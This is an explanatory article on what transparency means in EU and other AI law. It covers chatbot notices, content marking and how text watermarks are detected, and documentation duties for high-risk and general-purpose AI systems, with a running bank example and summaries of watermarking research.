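# The meanings of transparency in AI law, and what interpretability research can supply

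## What AI laws mean by transparency

In AI law, "transparency" covers several duties to give specified information about an AI system to a specified recipient. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains the largest set of these duties, and the EU's older data-protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adds a few more. Computer scientists use the word more narrowly, to mean knowledge of how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Interpretability research aims to produce that knowledge. Legal transparency duties vary widely in how much of it they require.

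### One bank, two systems

Suppose a bank uses AI in two places. A scoring model rates loan applicants, and a loan officer relies on the score in turning one of them down. On the bank's website, a chatbot answers customers' questions. The bank bought the scoring system from one software firm and the chatbot from another, and the chatbot runs on a large language model from a third company.

The AI Act assigns roles to all of them. The three suppliers are *providers*, because each develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The bank is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. The applicant is an *affected person*. The scoring model is a *high-risk AI system*, because Annex III lists credit scoring among the uses the Act regulates most heavily. The language model is a *general-purpose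 AI model*, which can perform many tasks and be built into many products.

These roles can shift or overlap. *Transparency towards Stakeholders*, a training text on data protection, gives the example of a financial institution that uses a system built for fraud detection to assess credit risk. The institution then takes on the provider's responsibilities, but the original developer must still share what it knows about the system's capabilities, limits and risks. A bank that builds its own scoring model is both provider and deployer.

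Here is what EU law may require somebody to disclose in the bank's case, leaving exceptions aside:

| Item | Who discloses | To whom | About what | Before or after the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI notice | Chatbot's provider | Customer | That the customer is talking to a machine | Before |
| Marking | Chatbot's provider | Anyone with software to detect the mark | That AI generated the content | Together with the output |
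| Model documentation | Language model's provider | Chatbot's provider | Intended tasks, architecture, licence, origin of the data | Before |
| Training-data summary | Language model's provider | The public | The content that went into training | Before |
| Technical documentation | Scoring system's provider | Authorities | Design, data, testing, risks | Before |
| Instructions for use | Scoring system's provider | Bank | Purpose, accuracy, limits, how to read a score | Before |
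| Notice to applicants | Bank | Applicant | That a model takes part in the decision, and its general logic | Before |
| Explanation of the refusal | Bank | Applicant | The model's part in the decision and the main reasons for it | After |
| Answers to an investigation | Bank or providers | Authorities | Records, data sets, in some cases source code | Usually after |

Most of this concerns a system in general, and its provider can write it down before anyone applies. The explanation of the refusal, however, concerns one decision about one person. People tend to have this explanation in mind when they say that the law requires AI to be explainable, but it is not typical of the rest of the table. The bank's two disclosures to the applicant are based on both the GDPR and the AI Act, and the GDPR's requirements apply at least where the decision counts as automated.

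### Three words with unsettled meanings

Article 3 of the AI Act defines provider, deployer and several dozen other terms, but not transparency. The closest thing to a definition is in recital 27, part of the Act's preamble, which guides how the law is read but isn't binding. It describes transparency as developing and using AI systems in a way that allows traceability and explainability, makes people aware that they are dealing with an AI, informs deployers of a system's capabilities and limits, and informs affected persons of their rights. These aims serve different audiences, and a provider could achieve one while failing at the others.

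Nor does the Act fix an amount. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) makes the complaint that it sets no tangible threshold for the transparency of high-risk systems, which leaves developers guessing whether their models will pass. The complaint is fair. (The same paper's claim that the Act never refers to explainability is mistaken, as recital 27 shows.)

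Standards bodies have tried to be more exact. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) is a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It treats three words as distinct:

- Transparency is the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who interact with it. It answers the question of what happened.
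- Explainability is a representation of the mechanisms underlying the system's operation, and answers how the system reached a decision.
- Interpretability is the meaning of the output in the context of what the system is for. It answers why the system made the decision.

These definitions are recent. A draft taxonomy from NIST (2021) instead tied transparency to whether the output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, and interpretability to whether someone could use the output to make a meaningful decision. The 2023 wording may also change, because NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is under revision. However, the White House ordered the revision to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, which doesn't affect these three words.

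ISO/IEC 22989, *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), is the international standard for AI vocabulary. It has separate clauses on AI explainability and AI transparency but none on interpretability. Under this standard, a system is transparent when appropriate information about it is available to the relevant stakeholders, and explainable when it can express the important factors behind a result in a way that humans can understand. ITI (2022), a technology trade body, uses the same wording for explainability and adds that its purpose is to answer the question "why".

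NIST and ISO/IEC use different terms for the answer to the refused applicant's question of why: NIST calls it interpretability, while ISO/IEC calls it explainability. NIST uses "explainability" to mean an account of the system's mechanisms, which the ISO/IEC definition does not require. If the bank's contract obliges its supplier to deliver "explainability", what the supplier must provide depends on which definition the contract follows.

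The ISO/IEC sense is more likely to prevail in Europe. BSI's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2023), the British edition of the vocabulary, records that the European standards organisations adopted it without modification in June 2023. The joint committee that took it over is also drafting standards for the AI Act. A proposal on the AI Standards Hub, a British site that follows AI standards, would define the missing word, interpretability, as how easily a stakeholder can grasp a system's objective, the reasons for its behaviour, whether it is working, and how different inputs could lead to different outputs.

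Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues measured the disagreement in *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*. They rated seven documents, including the final AI Act and ISO/IEC 22989, against 24 criteria, such as whether a document ties transparency to training data, to a system's failure modes or to the explanation of a particular output. No two documents had fully compatible conceptions of transparency. All but one included explaining outputs, while few required disclosing a model's learned weights. The ratings involved a good deal of judgement, and Genovesi and colleagues present the work as a pilot, but the main finding hardly depends on any single rating.

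A newer standard, ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), lists items of information and matches each to the stakeholders who might need it, rather than defining transparency as a single property. Its European edition, ISO/IEC (2025), includes access to a system's internal elements as one entry, alongside intended purposes, limitations, logging and risk management. For the bank, such a catalogue is more useful than another definition.

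### The transparency gap

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds methods for explaining models, use the words differently again. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, call a system interpretable when it is simple enough for a reasonably skilled person to follow from input to output without help. They call it explainable when its output comes with an automatically generated explanation. A system can be interpretable without being explainable. A linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, is interpretable to a statistician. Its weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so on this usage the model becomes explainable only once another tool puts them in terms a layperson can understand.

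They distinguish justification from both. A justification gives reasons to think a decision is good but doesn't explain how the system reached it. If the bank tells the applicant that the refusal followed its responsible-lending policy, that justification could be true and still reveal nothing about the score.

*Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2025) finds no clear consensus on the three terms within the field either, and proposes a working distinction. Interpretability in a broad sense means understanding how a system works in general, while in a narrow sense it means understanding why the system produced a certain output. The bank needs the broad kind to decide whether to buy the scoring system, and the applicant wants the narrow kind.

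Gyevnar and colleagues describe a "transparency gap" between explainable-AI research and the law that is more about purpose than vocabulary. They argue that the research treats transparency as an end, a property of an algorithm that a good method increases. The law treats it as a means to other things, such as holding someone accountable or letting a person contest a decision. A lawyer would therefore judge an explanation by what the recipient can do with it, rather than by whether it matches the model, as a researcher would.

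If the bank had the wrong income on file, an applicant who learns this can contest the refusal effectively without knowing anything about the model. An exact account of the model's three hundred weights probably wouldn't help the applicant contest anything.

Gyevnar and colleagues describe two risks. People may equate the legal idea of transparency with the technical one and so overlook harms that no algorithmic explanation addresses. Legislators may also overrate the technical methods and write requirements that nobody can meet. Their example of the second risk is the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which would have required the people overseeing a high-risk system to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. They judged this impossible for a black-box model, meaning one whose workings people cannot readily follow. The final Act requires those people to "properly understand" the "relevant"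 capacities and limitations, which is much more achievable.

The means-and-end contrast is a useful corrective, but it can be taken too far, because a means has to work. If the bank tells the applicant that it rejected her because of her short credit history, when the model's output actually depended on her postcode, she will contest the wrong thing. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves write that an incorrect explanation is arguably more damaging than none. So wherever the law requires reasons, lawyers as well as researchers have to consider *faithfulness*, which is whether the explanation matches what actually produced the output. The question doesn't arise when the law only requires a chatbot to be labelled.

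### What interpretability methods there are

An *interpretability method* is any technique for finding out why a model produces its outputs, whether from its behaviour or from its internals. The methods that bear on these duties fall into five families:

- Intrinsically interpretable models, such as a short decision tree or a points-based scorecard, have a structure that a person can read directly.
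- Feature attribution assigns each input a number for its share of the responsibility for an output, for instance how far the applicant's existing debts pulled the score down.
- Counterfactual explanations state which change to the inputs would have changed the output, such as an income €4,000 higher.
- Stated reasons are the account that a language model writes of its own answer, before giving it or afterwards.
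- Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

Feature attributions and counterfactuals are usually *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate method produces after the model is trained. Gyevnar and colleagues note that these explanations can distort the model's decision process, whereas an explanation read directly from an interpretable model is faithful to it by design. ISO/IEC (2025) cover both built-in interpretability and post-hoc explainers in TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability.

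### When the EU duties apply

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties due to start in stages. In July 2026 the EU changed the schedule through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The dates that matter for transparency are now these:

- 2 August 2025: duties on providers of general-purpose models began. Models already on the market have until 2 August 2027.
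- 2 August 2026: Article 50 began to apply, with its duties to tell people that they face an AI and to mark generated content. The Omnibus left this date alone.
- 2 December 2026: the marking duty reached generative systems that were on the market before August, after a four-month extension that also appears in the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline*.
- 2 December 2027: the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III begin, credit scoring included. The original date was 2 August 2026.
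- 2 August 2028: the same rules begin for AI in products that Annex I covers, such as medical devices. The original date was 2 August 2027.

The EU says it delayed because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready. This supports the complaint about missing thresholds, since the standards were supposed to provide them.

For the bank, the chatbot duties already apply. Most of the AI Act's duties on the scoring model start in a year, though some may never apply. Under the amended Article 111, the Act covers a high-risk system that was on the market before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union applies this rule to a system's type and model, so a supplier that lawfully sells one copy in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies without the new obligations. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August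 2030 regardless, but a private bank could keep using an old scoring model outside these rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

Article 86 gives affected people a right to an explanation. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in another chapter. But it covers only decisions that rest on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed part. It is therefore unclear whether an applicant whom the bank refuses today can invoke Article 86. She can still rely on the GDPR, which the Omnibus on AI did not amend.

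### A test about internals

A practical way to tell which of these duties need interpretability research is to ask whether someone who knew nothing about the model's internals could fully meet each one. This is more practical than relying on definitions, because too many are in use to settle the question.

Internals are the numbers that a model learned in training and the computations it performs with them between input and output. The person in the test may have everything else: contracts, design records, training data, test results, and permission to run the model on any input. Knowing the internals must also include understanding them. The AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to state its architecture and number of parameters, but someone can copy both from a file without understanding the model. Schnurr points out that a large language model's billions of parameter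 values specify it completely but do little to help a person understand it.

The chatbot notice passes the test because whoever designs the bank's website can write it. The refused loan is harder to judge. The person in the test could produce many feature attributions and counterfactuals, since these require only running the model on altered inputs. Whether that would fully meet the duty depends on what the applicant is entitled to know. If she is entitled to know the factors that actually moved her score, an explanation made from outside the model satisfies the law only when it identifies those factors correctly, and checking that may require looking inside the model.

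## Telling people they are dealing with AI and marking AI output

The notice on the bank's chatbot is the simplest of four duties in Article 50 of the AI Act. Providers bear two of them and deployers the other two. Each duty has an exception for some uses of AI in fighting crime, and the table lists the other exceptions.

| Duty | Who bears it | What it covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
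| Notice of interaction, 50(1) | Provider | Systems that deal directly with people, such as chatbots and voice assistants | Cases where the AI is obvious |
| Machine-readable marking, 50(2) | Provider | Generated or altered audio, images, video and text | Standard editing, and output that does not substantially alter the input |
| Notice of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation, 50(3) | Deployer | People exposed to such a system | None |
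| Labelling, 50(4) | Deployer | Deepfakes, and published text on matters of public interest | Text with human review and an accountable editor; lighter rules for art and satire |

Emotion recognition systems infer feelings from a face or a voice. Biometric categorisation systems sort people into groups, such as age bands, by their physical traits. If the bank used software to guess which callers were angry, it would have to tell callers it was doing so. Article 50 would not require it to explain the software's purpose, according to the European Commission's FAQ, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Data-protection law may well require that explanation. Giving notice also does not make the system lawful. The law firm Paul, Weiss warns that the Act often prohibits such systems or treats them as high-risk.

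Under the Act, a deepfake is an AI-generated or AI-altered image, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The deployer's intention doesn't matter. If the bank publishes a synthetic video of its chief executive, viewers must be able to see or hear the label without special software, so the bank can't rely on the invisible mark that the video tool's provider put in the file.

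The labelling duty is narrower for text. It probably covers an AI-written commentary on interest rates on the bank's website, because the European Commission counts economic and financial developments among matters of public interest. Paul, Weiss note that it doesn't cover product descriptions. It also doesn't cover a chatbot reply that only the person who asked will see.

People must receive all this information clearly and no later than their first contact with the system or the content. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

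### Hard cases in the guidelines

The European Commission published guidelines on Article 50 less than two weeks before the duties began. On 20 July it approved only their content and left formal adoption until every translation was ready, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). Its website now describes the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The website gives no adoption date, but the most likely date is on or shortly before 5 November 2026, when the Commission last updated the entry.

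The exact day matters little in practice. *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*, a briefing from the Irish law firm William Fry, points out that the guidelines are non-binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over what the Act means. National authorities will still use the guidelines as their starting point.

A provider can skip the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are dealing with an AI. Under the guidelines, this exception is narrow. General awareness that chatbots exist is not enough, because people may still fail to recognise one in a given conversation. A coding assistant for professional developers does qualify. The law firm Ropes & Gray adds that the test is based on an average member of the system's actual audience, so a product that children or older people are likely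 to use will need a notice more often. The bank's chatbot serves the general public, so it should carry a notice. Calling it an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the terms and conditions is not enough.

Suppose a customer asks an AI agent to dispute a charge with a shop. The agent might deal only with the shop's software, or it might write to a shop assistant who never chose to talk to a machine. If the provider can't predict which, it must design the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The Commission's guidelines also require the agent to disclose on whose behalf it acts. This is useful to the shop assistant, but the requirement is hard to find in Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, so a court could reasonably disagree with the Commission.

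The marking duty doesn't cover program code, which the Commission regards as technical instructions rather than the kind of text the Act was meant to cover. Plain-language documents that accompany code, such as README files and commit messages, aren't automatically exempt. Ropes & Gray consider the boundary unclear, and comments inside the code are an obvious candidate for dispute. According to William Fry, standard edits such as grammar correction and translation don't need a mark either, but AI-written summaries do, as do paraphrases that change meaning, style or structure.

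AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if it has gone through human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance, including the facts, not just the spelling. For example, a bank can publish AI-drafted commentary on interest rates without a label if its economist checks the text and can approve or reject it, and the bank publicly names whoever is responsible. If the marketing department then has a chatbot rewrite the commentary, the exception no longer applies.

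Under this exception, a reader of the reviewed commentary is not told that AI drafted it, but can hold someone responsible for its content. The Act accepts that accountability as a substitute for knowing the text's origin.

### How software detects a text watermark

An image file can record its origin in its metadata, the descriptive information stored with the picture. Text in a chat window has nowhere to store such a record, so the mark has to be in the choice of words.

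Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues described an influential way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software then draws one at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes the draw:

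1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding token to split the vocabulary into a "green" list, containing a share γ of all tokens, and a "red" list. The split looks random and changes from token to token.
2. It slightly raises the chance of every green token.
3. It draws the next token as usual.

A reader notices nothing, since there are usually several acceptable next words. Someone with the key can recreate each split and count how many tokens in a text are green. Call that count *g* and the number of tokens *T*. In text written without the watermark, each token has a chance γ of being green, so the expected count is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector measures how far the actual count lies above the expected one, in standard deviations:

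z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

If half the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens by chance, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. A text with 130 green tokens has 30 more than expected, which gives a z-score of 30/7.1, or about 4.2. Unmarked text would score that high roughly once in 90,000 tries. A university that used this score as its threshold and checked 90,000 essays written by students themselves should expect about one false alarm.

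The result depends heavily on length. A 50-token text with the same 65% share of green tokens has a z of only 2.1, which about one in 60 unmarked texts would reach by chance. The result also depends on how much freedom the model had in choosing tokens. When the next token is nearly forced, as in a telephone number or a quotation, a small push towards green doesn't change the choice, so there is nothing to detect.

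Other schemes choose the tokens differently, but their detectors also test whether a text fits a secret key better than expected by chance.

### What the code of practice requires

Article 50(2) requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not specify a technique. The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) provides the detail. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it. The Code is voluntary, and following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, but the Commission and the member states' AI Board have judged it adequate. A provider that doesn't sign must justify its own methods and can expect more questions.

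The Code acknowledges that no single technique now meets all four requirements. Signatories must therefore apply two layers of marking to images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata, which reveals tampering, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The Code names no product, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that the only existing technology that fits the description of the metadata is C2PA, an open standard for signed records of where a file came from.

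Loose text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only the watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) doesn't need even that, because current methods can't mark it with even basic reliability. Many of the bank chatbot's answers will be that short. Bontcheva and colleagues expect the threshold to fall as methods improve.

Signatories to the Code must also supply a detector, normally for free. The law firm Paul, Weiss says this goes beyond the Act's express marking obligation. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission's explanatory page, says the Code adds no new obligations. The Commission has the stronger argument, because Article 50(2) requires output to be "detectable" as well as marked, and nobody else can detect a watermark if only the provider has the key.

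Oddly, then, the Code lets providers restrict detectors for loose text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists, researchers and schools, because weak results might mislead the public. That concern is fair, since detection is less reliable on short texts. But the restriction leaves ordinary readers unable to check a suspicious message, and William Fry reports that the guidelines expect detection to be available to the people exposed to the content. The Code treats the restriction as temporary, until text detectors improve.

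Under the Code, marks should, as far as feasible, withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, translation into another language and back, and even printing and scanning. Providers must also test their marks against deliberate removal and forgery, but the Code sets no passing threshold for robustness. Garina (2026) observes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that common benchmarks don't exist yet, so providers will at first rely on their own tests. Authorities may therefore find it hard to compare different providers' claims of robustness.

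Different providers' detectors don't yet work together, so somebody who finds an unlabelled picture may have to try one after another. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to fix this, for example with a shared service or a public signal in the content that indicates which detector to use.

### How well marks survive editing

Metadata is easy to lose. For example, a screenshot creates a new file without the original's signed metadata, so the Code also requires a watermark.

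Editing weakens a text watermark, and the formula can be used to calculate by how much. Suppose an editor changes enough of the 200-token text that half the checks become coin tosses. The expected green count falls from 130 to 115, and z falls from 4.2 to 2.1. Changing a quarter of the tokens may be enough to do this, because each split in the scheme above depends on the preceding token, so one replaced token can disturb two checks. To get back to 4.2, the detector would need a similarly edited text four times as long, or 800 tokens.

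*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar result for watermarked passages that people had rewritten. The detector could still find the watermark, but it needed about 800 tokens on average when the researchers allowed one false alarm in 100,000. The watermark may therefore still be detectable in a rewritten essay, but probably not in a rewritten email.

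Determined attackers are better at defeating watermarks than casual editors. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, queried watermarked models and used the answers to work out approximately which tokens the secret rules favoured. For less than $50, they could remove or forge marks with an average success rate above 80%. Image watermarks are also vulnerable. Kassis and Hengartner (2025), in *UnMarker*, altered watermarked images without knowing the watermarking schemes. They cut the best detection rate to 43% for schemes that hide a mark in an image's overall structure, which had seemed the hardest to break.

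These tests covered published research schemes, not the systems that providers now run under the Code, but they still affect how to read a detector's result. A strong positive on a long text is good evidence that a particular model wrote much of it, unless somebody had a motive to forge the mark. A negative is only weak evidence that a human wrote the text, because it might be too short, an editor might have rewritten it, or it might come from a model with no watermark.

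### What providers have done

By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed the Code, according to the European Commission. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Amazon, xAI and DeepSeek were not on that list. They must still mark the output of any generative systems they have on the EU market, and since 2 December 2026 this has included systems that were on the market before August.

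Google already had a watermark, SynthID. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) describes partnerships on it with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI. Anthropic announced in August that future Claude models would watermark their text. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the method adds no hidden characters and that the watermark contains no information that could identify a user or a conversation.

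Critics of Anthropic's announcement complained that a watermark must make writing worse because it influences which words the model picks. Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the Code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, which the 200-token threshold excludes. A scheme like the green list does change individual word choices, but the best evidence on whether readers would notice favours Bontcheva. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million Gemini responses, some with SynthID's text watermark and some without, and found no meaningful difference.

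### Rules outside the EU

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower than Article 50(1). It forbids using an undisclosed bot online to deceive people in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A prosecutor has to show intent to mislead, whereas an EU provider breaches its duty simply by leaving out a notice the Act requires.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on much AI-generated content as well as a hidden record in the file's metadata. Unlike Article 50, they also require online platforms to check uploads for that record and label content that they confirm or suspect to be synthetic. This helps with content whose creator did not label it.

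South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses must tell users in advance when a product relies on generative AI or on "high-impact" AI, a category similar to the EU's high-risk systems. They must also mark generated output and clearly flag realistic fakes. The maximum fine for failing to give advance notice is 30 million won (less than €20,000). The government announced a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines.

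### Origin without internals

All these rules concern whether AI is being used or where content came from. Nearly all of them, like the chatbot notice, can be followed without knowing anything about a model's internals. To label a deepfake, for example, the bank's press office only needs to know that it used AI to make the video.

To watermark text, the provider needs only the probabilities that the model outputs and control over the random draw that picks each word. It doesn't need to know why the model gave one word a higher probability than another. In the green-list scheme, the detector doesn't even need to run the model, because it works from the text, the key and the way the text divides into tokens.

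The duties therefore reveal little. Bontcheva and colleagues state that a label shows content's artificial origin but is not a guide to its trustworthiness. If the bank's chatbot quotes a customer the wrong fee, a perfect notice and watermark will establish that a machine wrote the answer but won't help anyone find out why it was wrong.

Knowledge of a model's internals might help with watermarking and forensic detection. If a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, a user can delete the software step that adds the watermark. A more durable watermark would have to be part of the weights, and research on how models store what they learn could help engineers put it there. Forensic detection looks for traces that a model leaves in its output without any deliberate mark, and a better understanding of why models leave these traces might improve detection. The Code makes forensic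 detection optional, however, because the available tools are not yet good enough to meet the Act's requirements.

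## Technical documentation and the power to inspect

The AI Act requires providers to keep records of how an AI system was built, what it was trained to do and how often it fails. The Act also lets authorities examine some systems directly. Providers can write most of the records without interpretability research, but examining a system may require it.

### Three lists of contents

The Act sets out the required contents in three annexes:

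| | Annex IV | Annex XI | Annex XII |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | High-risk systems, such as the bank's scoring model | General-purpose models, such as the one behind the chatbot | General-purpose models |
| Author | The system's provider | The model's provider | The model's provider |
| Reader | Authorities and, for some systems, an outside assessor | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Companies that build systems on the model |
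| Items closest to interpretability | General logic; measures that help people interpret outputs | What the model is designed to optimise for; relevance of its parameters | None |

Neither the public nor the refused applicant sees any of these files. The bank receives only the instructions for use, which are one item in the Annex IV file.

Article 11 of the European Union's AI Act, as amended, requires the scoring system's provider to complete its technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation must show that the system meets the high-risk requirements and allow authorities to assess compliance. Smaller suppliers may use a simplified form. The Omnibus extended that option to "small mid-caps", companies that have outgrown the small-business category but have fewer than 750 employees, so many vendors of scoring software could probably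 use it.

Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an independent assessor before the first sale. A credit-scoring provider assesses its own system, and nobody outside the company has to read its technical documentation unless an authority requests it.

### What "general logic" requires

Two items in the European Commission's *Annex IV* come closest to interpretability. Point 2(b) requires the design specifications, "namely the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". These include the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system is designed to optimise for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) requires an assessment of "the technical measures needed to facilitate the interpretation of the outputs" by deployers.

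The important word in point 2(b) is "design". Developers choose a model's structure, its inputs and the quantity it should predict, and they can write all of this down, but they don't choose the rules it learns in training. On the most natural reading, a provider can describe the general logic of a neural network without knowing what rules it learned.

"The relevance of the different parameters" is harder to read that way. Engineers usually use "parameters" for the numbers a model learns, but lawyers often use the word for the factors that go into a decision. For some models the difference hardly matters. Suppose the bank's scoring model is a logistic regression with three hundred weights, which calculates the probability *p* that an applicant will default:

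log(p / (1 − p)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀

Each *x* is a fact about the applicant, each *w* is a learned weight, and *b* is a constant. If the weight on "missed a payment last year" is 0.7, a missed payment multiplies the odds of default by e^0.7, or about two, all else equal. A table of the weights gives the relevance of every parameter in both senses, so the provider could file that table.

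Suppose the supplier instead uses boosted trees, a method that adds up the outputs of several hundred small decision trees. No single number in the model shows how much an applicant's debts matter. The supplier can still measure an input's relevance without looking inside the model, by randomly shuffling that input among past applicants and checking how much worse the predictions become. Say the model originally rates the defaulter as riskier in 80% of pairs where one person defaulted and the other repaid. If shuffling existing debts cuts this to 71%, the model depends heavily on debts.

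This method can understate an input's importance when other inputs carry similar information, and an authority might worry about just these cases. Income and property value partly track postcode, so they can make up for much of the information lost when postcodes are shuffled. Shuffling might therefore cut the figure only to 79% even if the model uses postcode to change many individual scores. A careful supplier would also shuffle related inputs together and report how it did so.

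Annex IV sets no pass mark, but a sufficient answer for the bank's model would probably contain at least:

- the outcome that the model predicts, for example three missed payments within a year, and the measure of error that training minimised;
- the inputs, the reasons for using them, and any that the developers deliberately left out;
- the type of model, how it combines the inputs, and how much each one matters overall, with the method of measurement;
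- how a probability becomes a score, and a score a recommendation to refuse;
- what the loan officer sees beside the score, and evidence that it helps officers interpret the score correctly.

Together, points 2(e) and 2(g) may require more than many providers expect. Point 2(e) requires only an assessment of the measures, and a provider could satisfy it by writing that the screen displays the five factors that lowered the score most. But point 2(g) requires the metrics the provider used to measure compliance with the other high-risk requirements, including the Article 13 requirement that deployers can interpret the output. If the provider relies on the five factors to meet that requirement, the file should report how the provider tested them. Asking loan officers only whether they found the factors helpful would not test faithfulness, because officers can find a wrong explanation helpful.

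### Documentation of general-purpose models

*Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), which covers providers of general-purpose models, repeats the phrases about what the model is designed to optimise for and the relevance of the parameters, but adds "as applicable". These models are much larger, and nobody could state the relevance of each parameter in a model with hundreds of billions of them.

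The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025, offers a more modest reading. This code is separate from the one on marking content, but signing it is also voluntary. Its Model Documentation Form combines Annexes XI and XII and shows who receives each entry. The form covers the relevance of parameters under the training process, an entry which calls for a general description of a few hundred words. The sample answer describes a model that starts with random weights, learns to predict the next word, and then trains further on human preferences, but it doesn't mention what the weights came to represent.

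The Act requires more documentation for the most capable models, which it classes as having "systemic risk". Their providers must describe their evaluations and results, how they adapted the model after its initial training, and any adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. All of this concerns how the model behaves and how people handled it.

The chatbot's maker is entitled to much less. The European Commission's *Annex XII* covers details such as the model's intended tasks, maximum input size, licence and architecture, and the type and origin of its data. It doesn't list evaluation results, but it is only a minimum. The European Commission's *Article 53* separately requires the information to give builders "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to protection for trade secrets. A provider that knows its model often invents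 fees would have difficulty defending a decision to leave this out because Annex XII doesn't list it.

Openly released models are exempt from both annexes if they carry no systemic risk and their licence and published information meet certain conditions, including that the weights are public. Public weights let outside researchers study a model's internals, but the exemption leaves the chatbot's maker without the description it would otherwise receive.

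Suppliers must also pass information down the supply chain for high-risk systems. If the scoring system's provider buys a model from another company, the two must agree in writing what information and technical access the seller will provide. If a financial institution turns a fraud detector into a credit-risk tool, the detector's developer must share documentation and targeted technical access, among other things. The developer has no such duty if it clearly specified that nobody should change the product into a high-risk system. A prudent developer will include that restriction in its terms, leaving the institution to write its Annex IV file without the developer's help.

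### Standards for filling in the file

Technical standards could specify how much detail is enough. ISO/IEC 12792, the international taxonomy of transparency information, groups its items by whether they concern the context of use, the system, the model or the data. It gives suppliers good headings but doesn't specify how much to write under each.

IEEE 7001, a standard for autonomous systems from the engineering association IEEE, grades transparency from 0 to 5, separately for each audience, including users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and expert advisers in legal proceedings. For users, the lower levels require materials such as a manual. Level 3 requires a function that explains on demand what the system has just done, and level 4 requires one that explains what the system would do in a situation the user describes. The standard defines transparency as honest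 information that bears on the causes of the system's behaviour, which comes close to requiring faithfulness. A buyer such as the bank could write "level 3 for users" into a contract and have some idea of what it would receive.

Neither standard gives a provider legal protection under the AI Act. Only a harmonised European standard does, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European standards bodies are drafting several, of which the most relevant here is prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the drafts on risk management and quality management were still unfinished in December 2025. If a provider has no harmonised standard to follow, Annex IV requires it to describe in detail the solutions it adopted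 instead.

Buscemi and colleagues tried to fill the gap by turning the Act's requirements into checks an assessor could carry out. Their five checks on the technical documentation cover the system's purpose, design, data and test results, and a map from each legal requirement to the evidence. Only the check on test results involves testing; for the other four, the assessor reviews documents and procedures. Under Article 13, the assessor separately checks whether the system explains its outputs understandably, using a recognised technique such as feature attribution.

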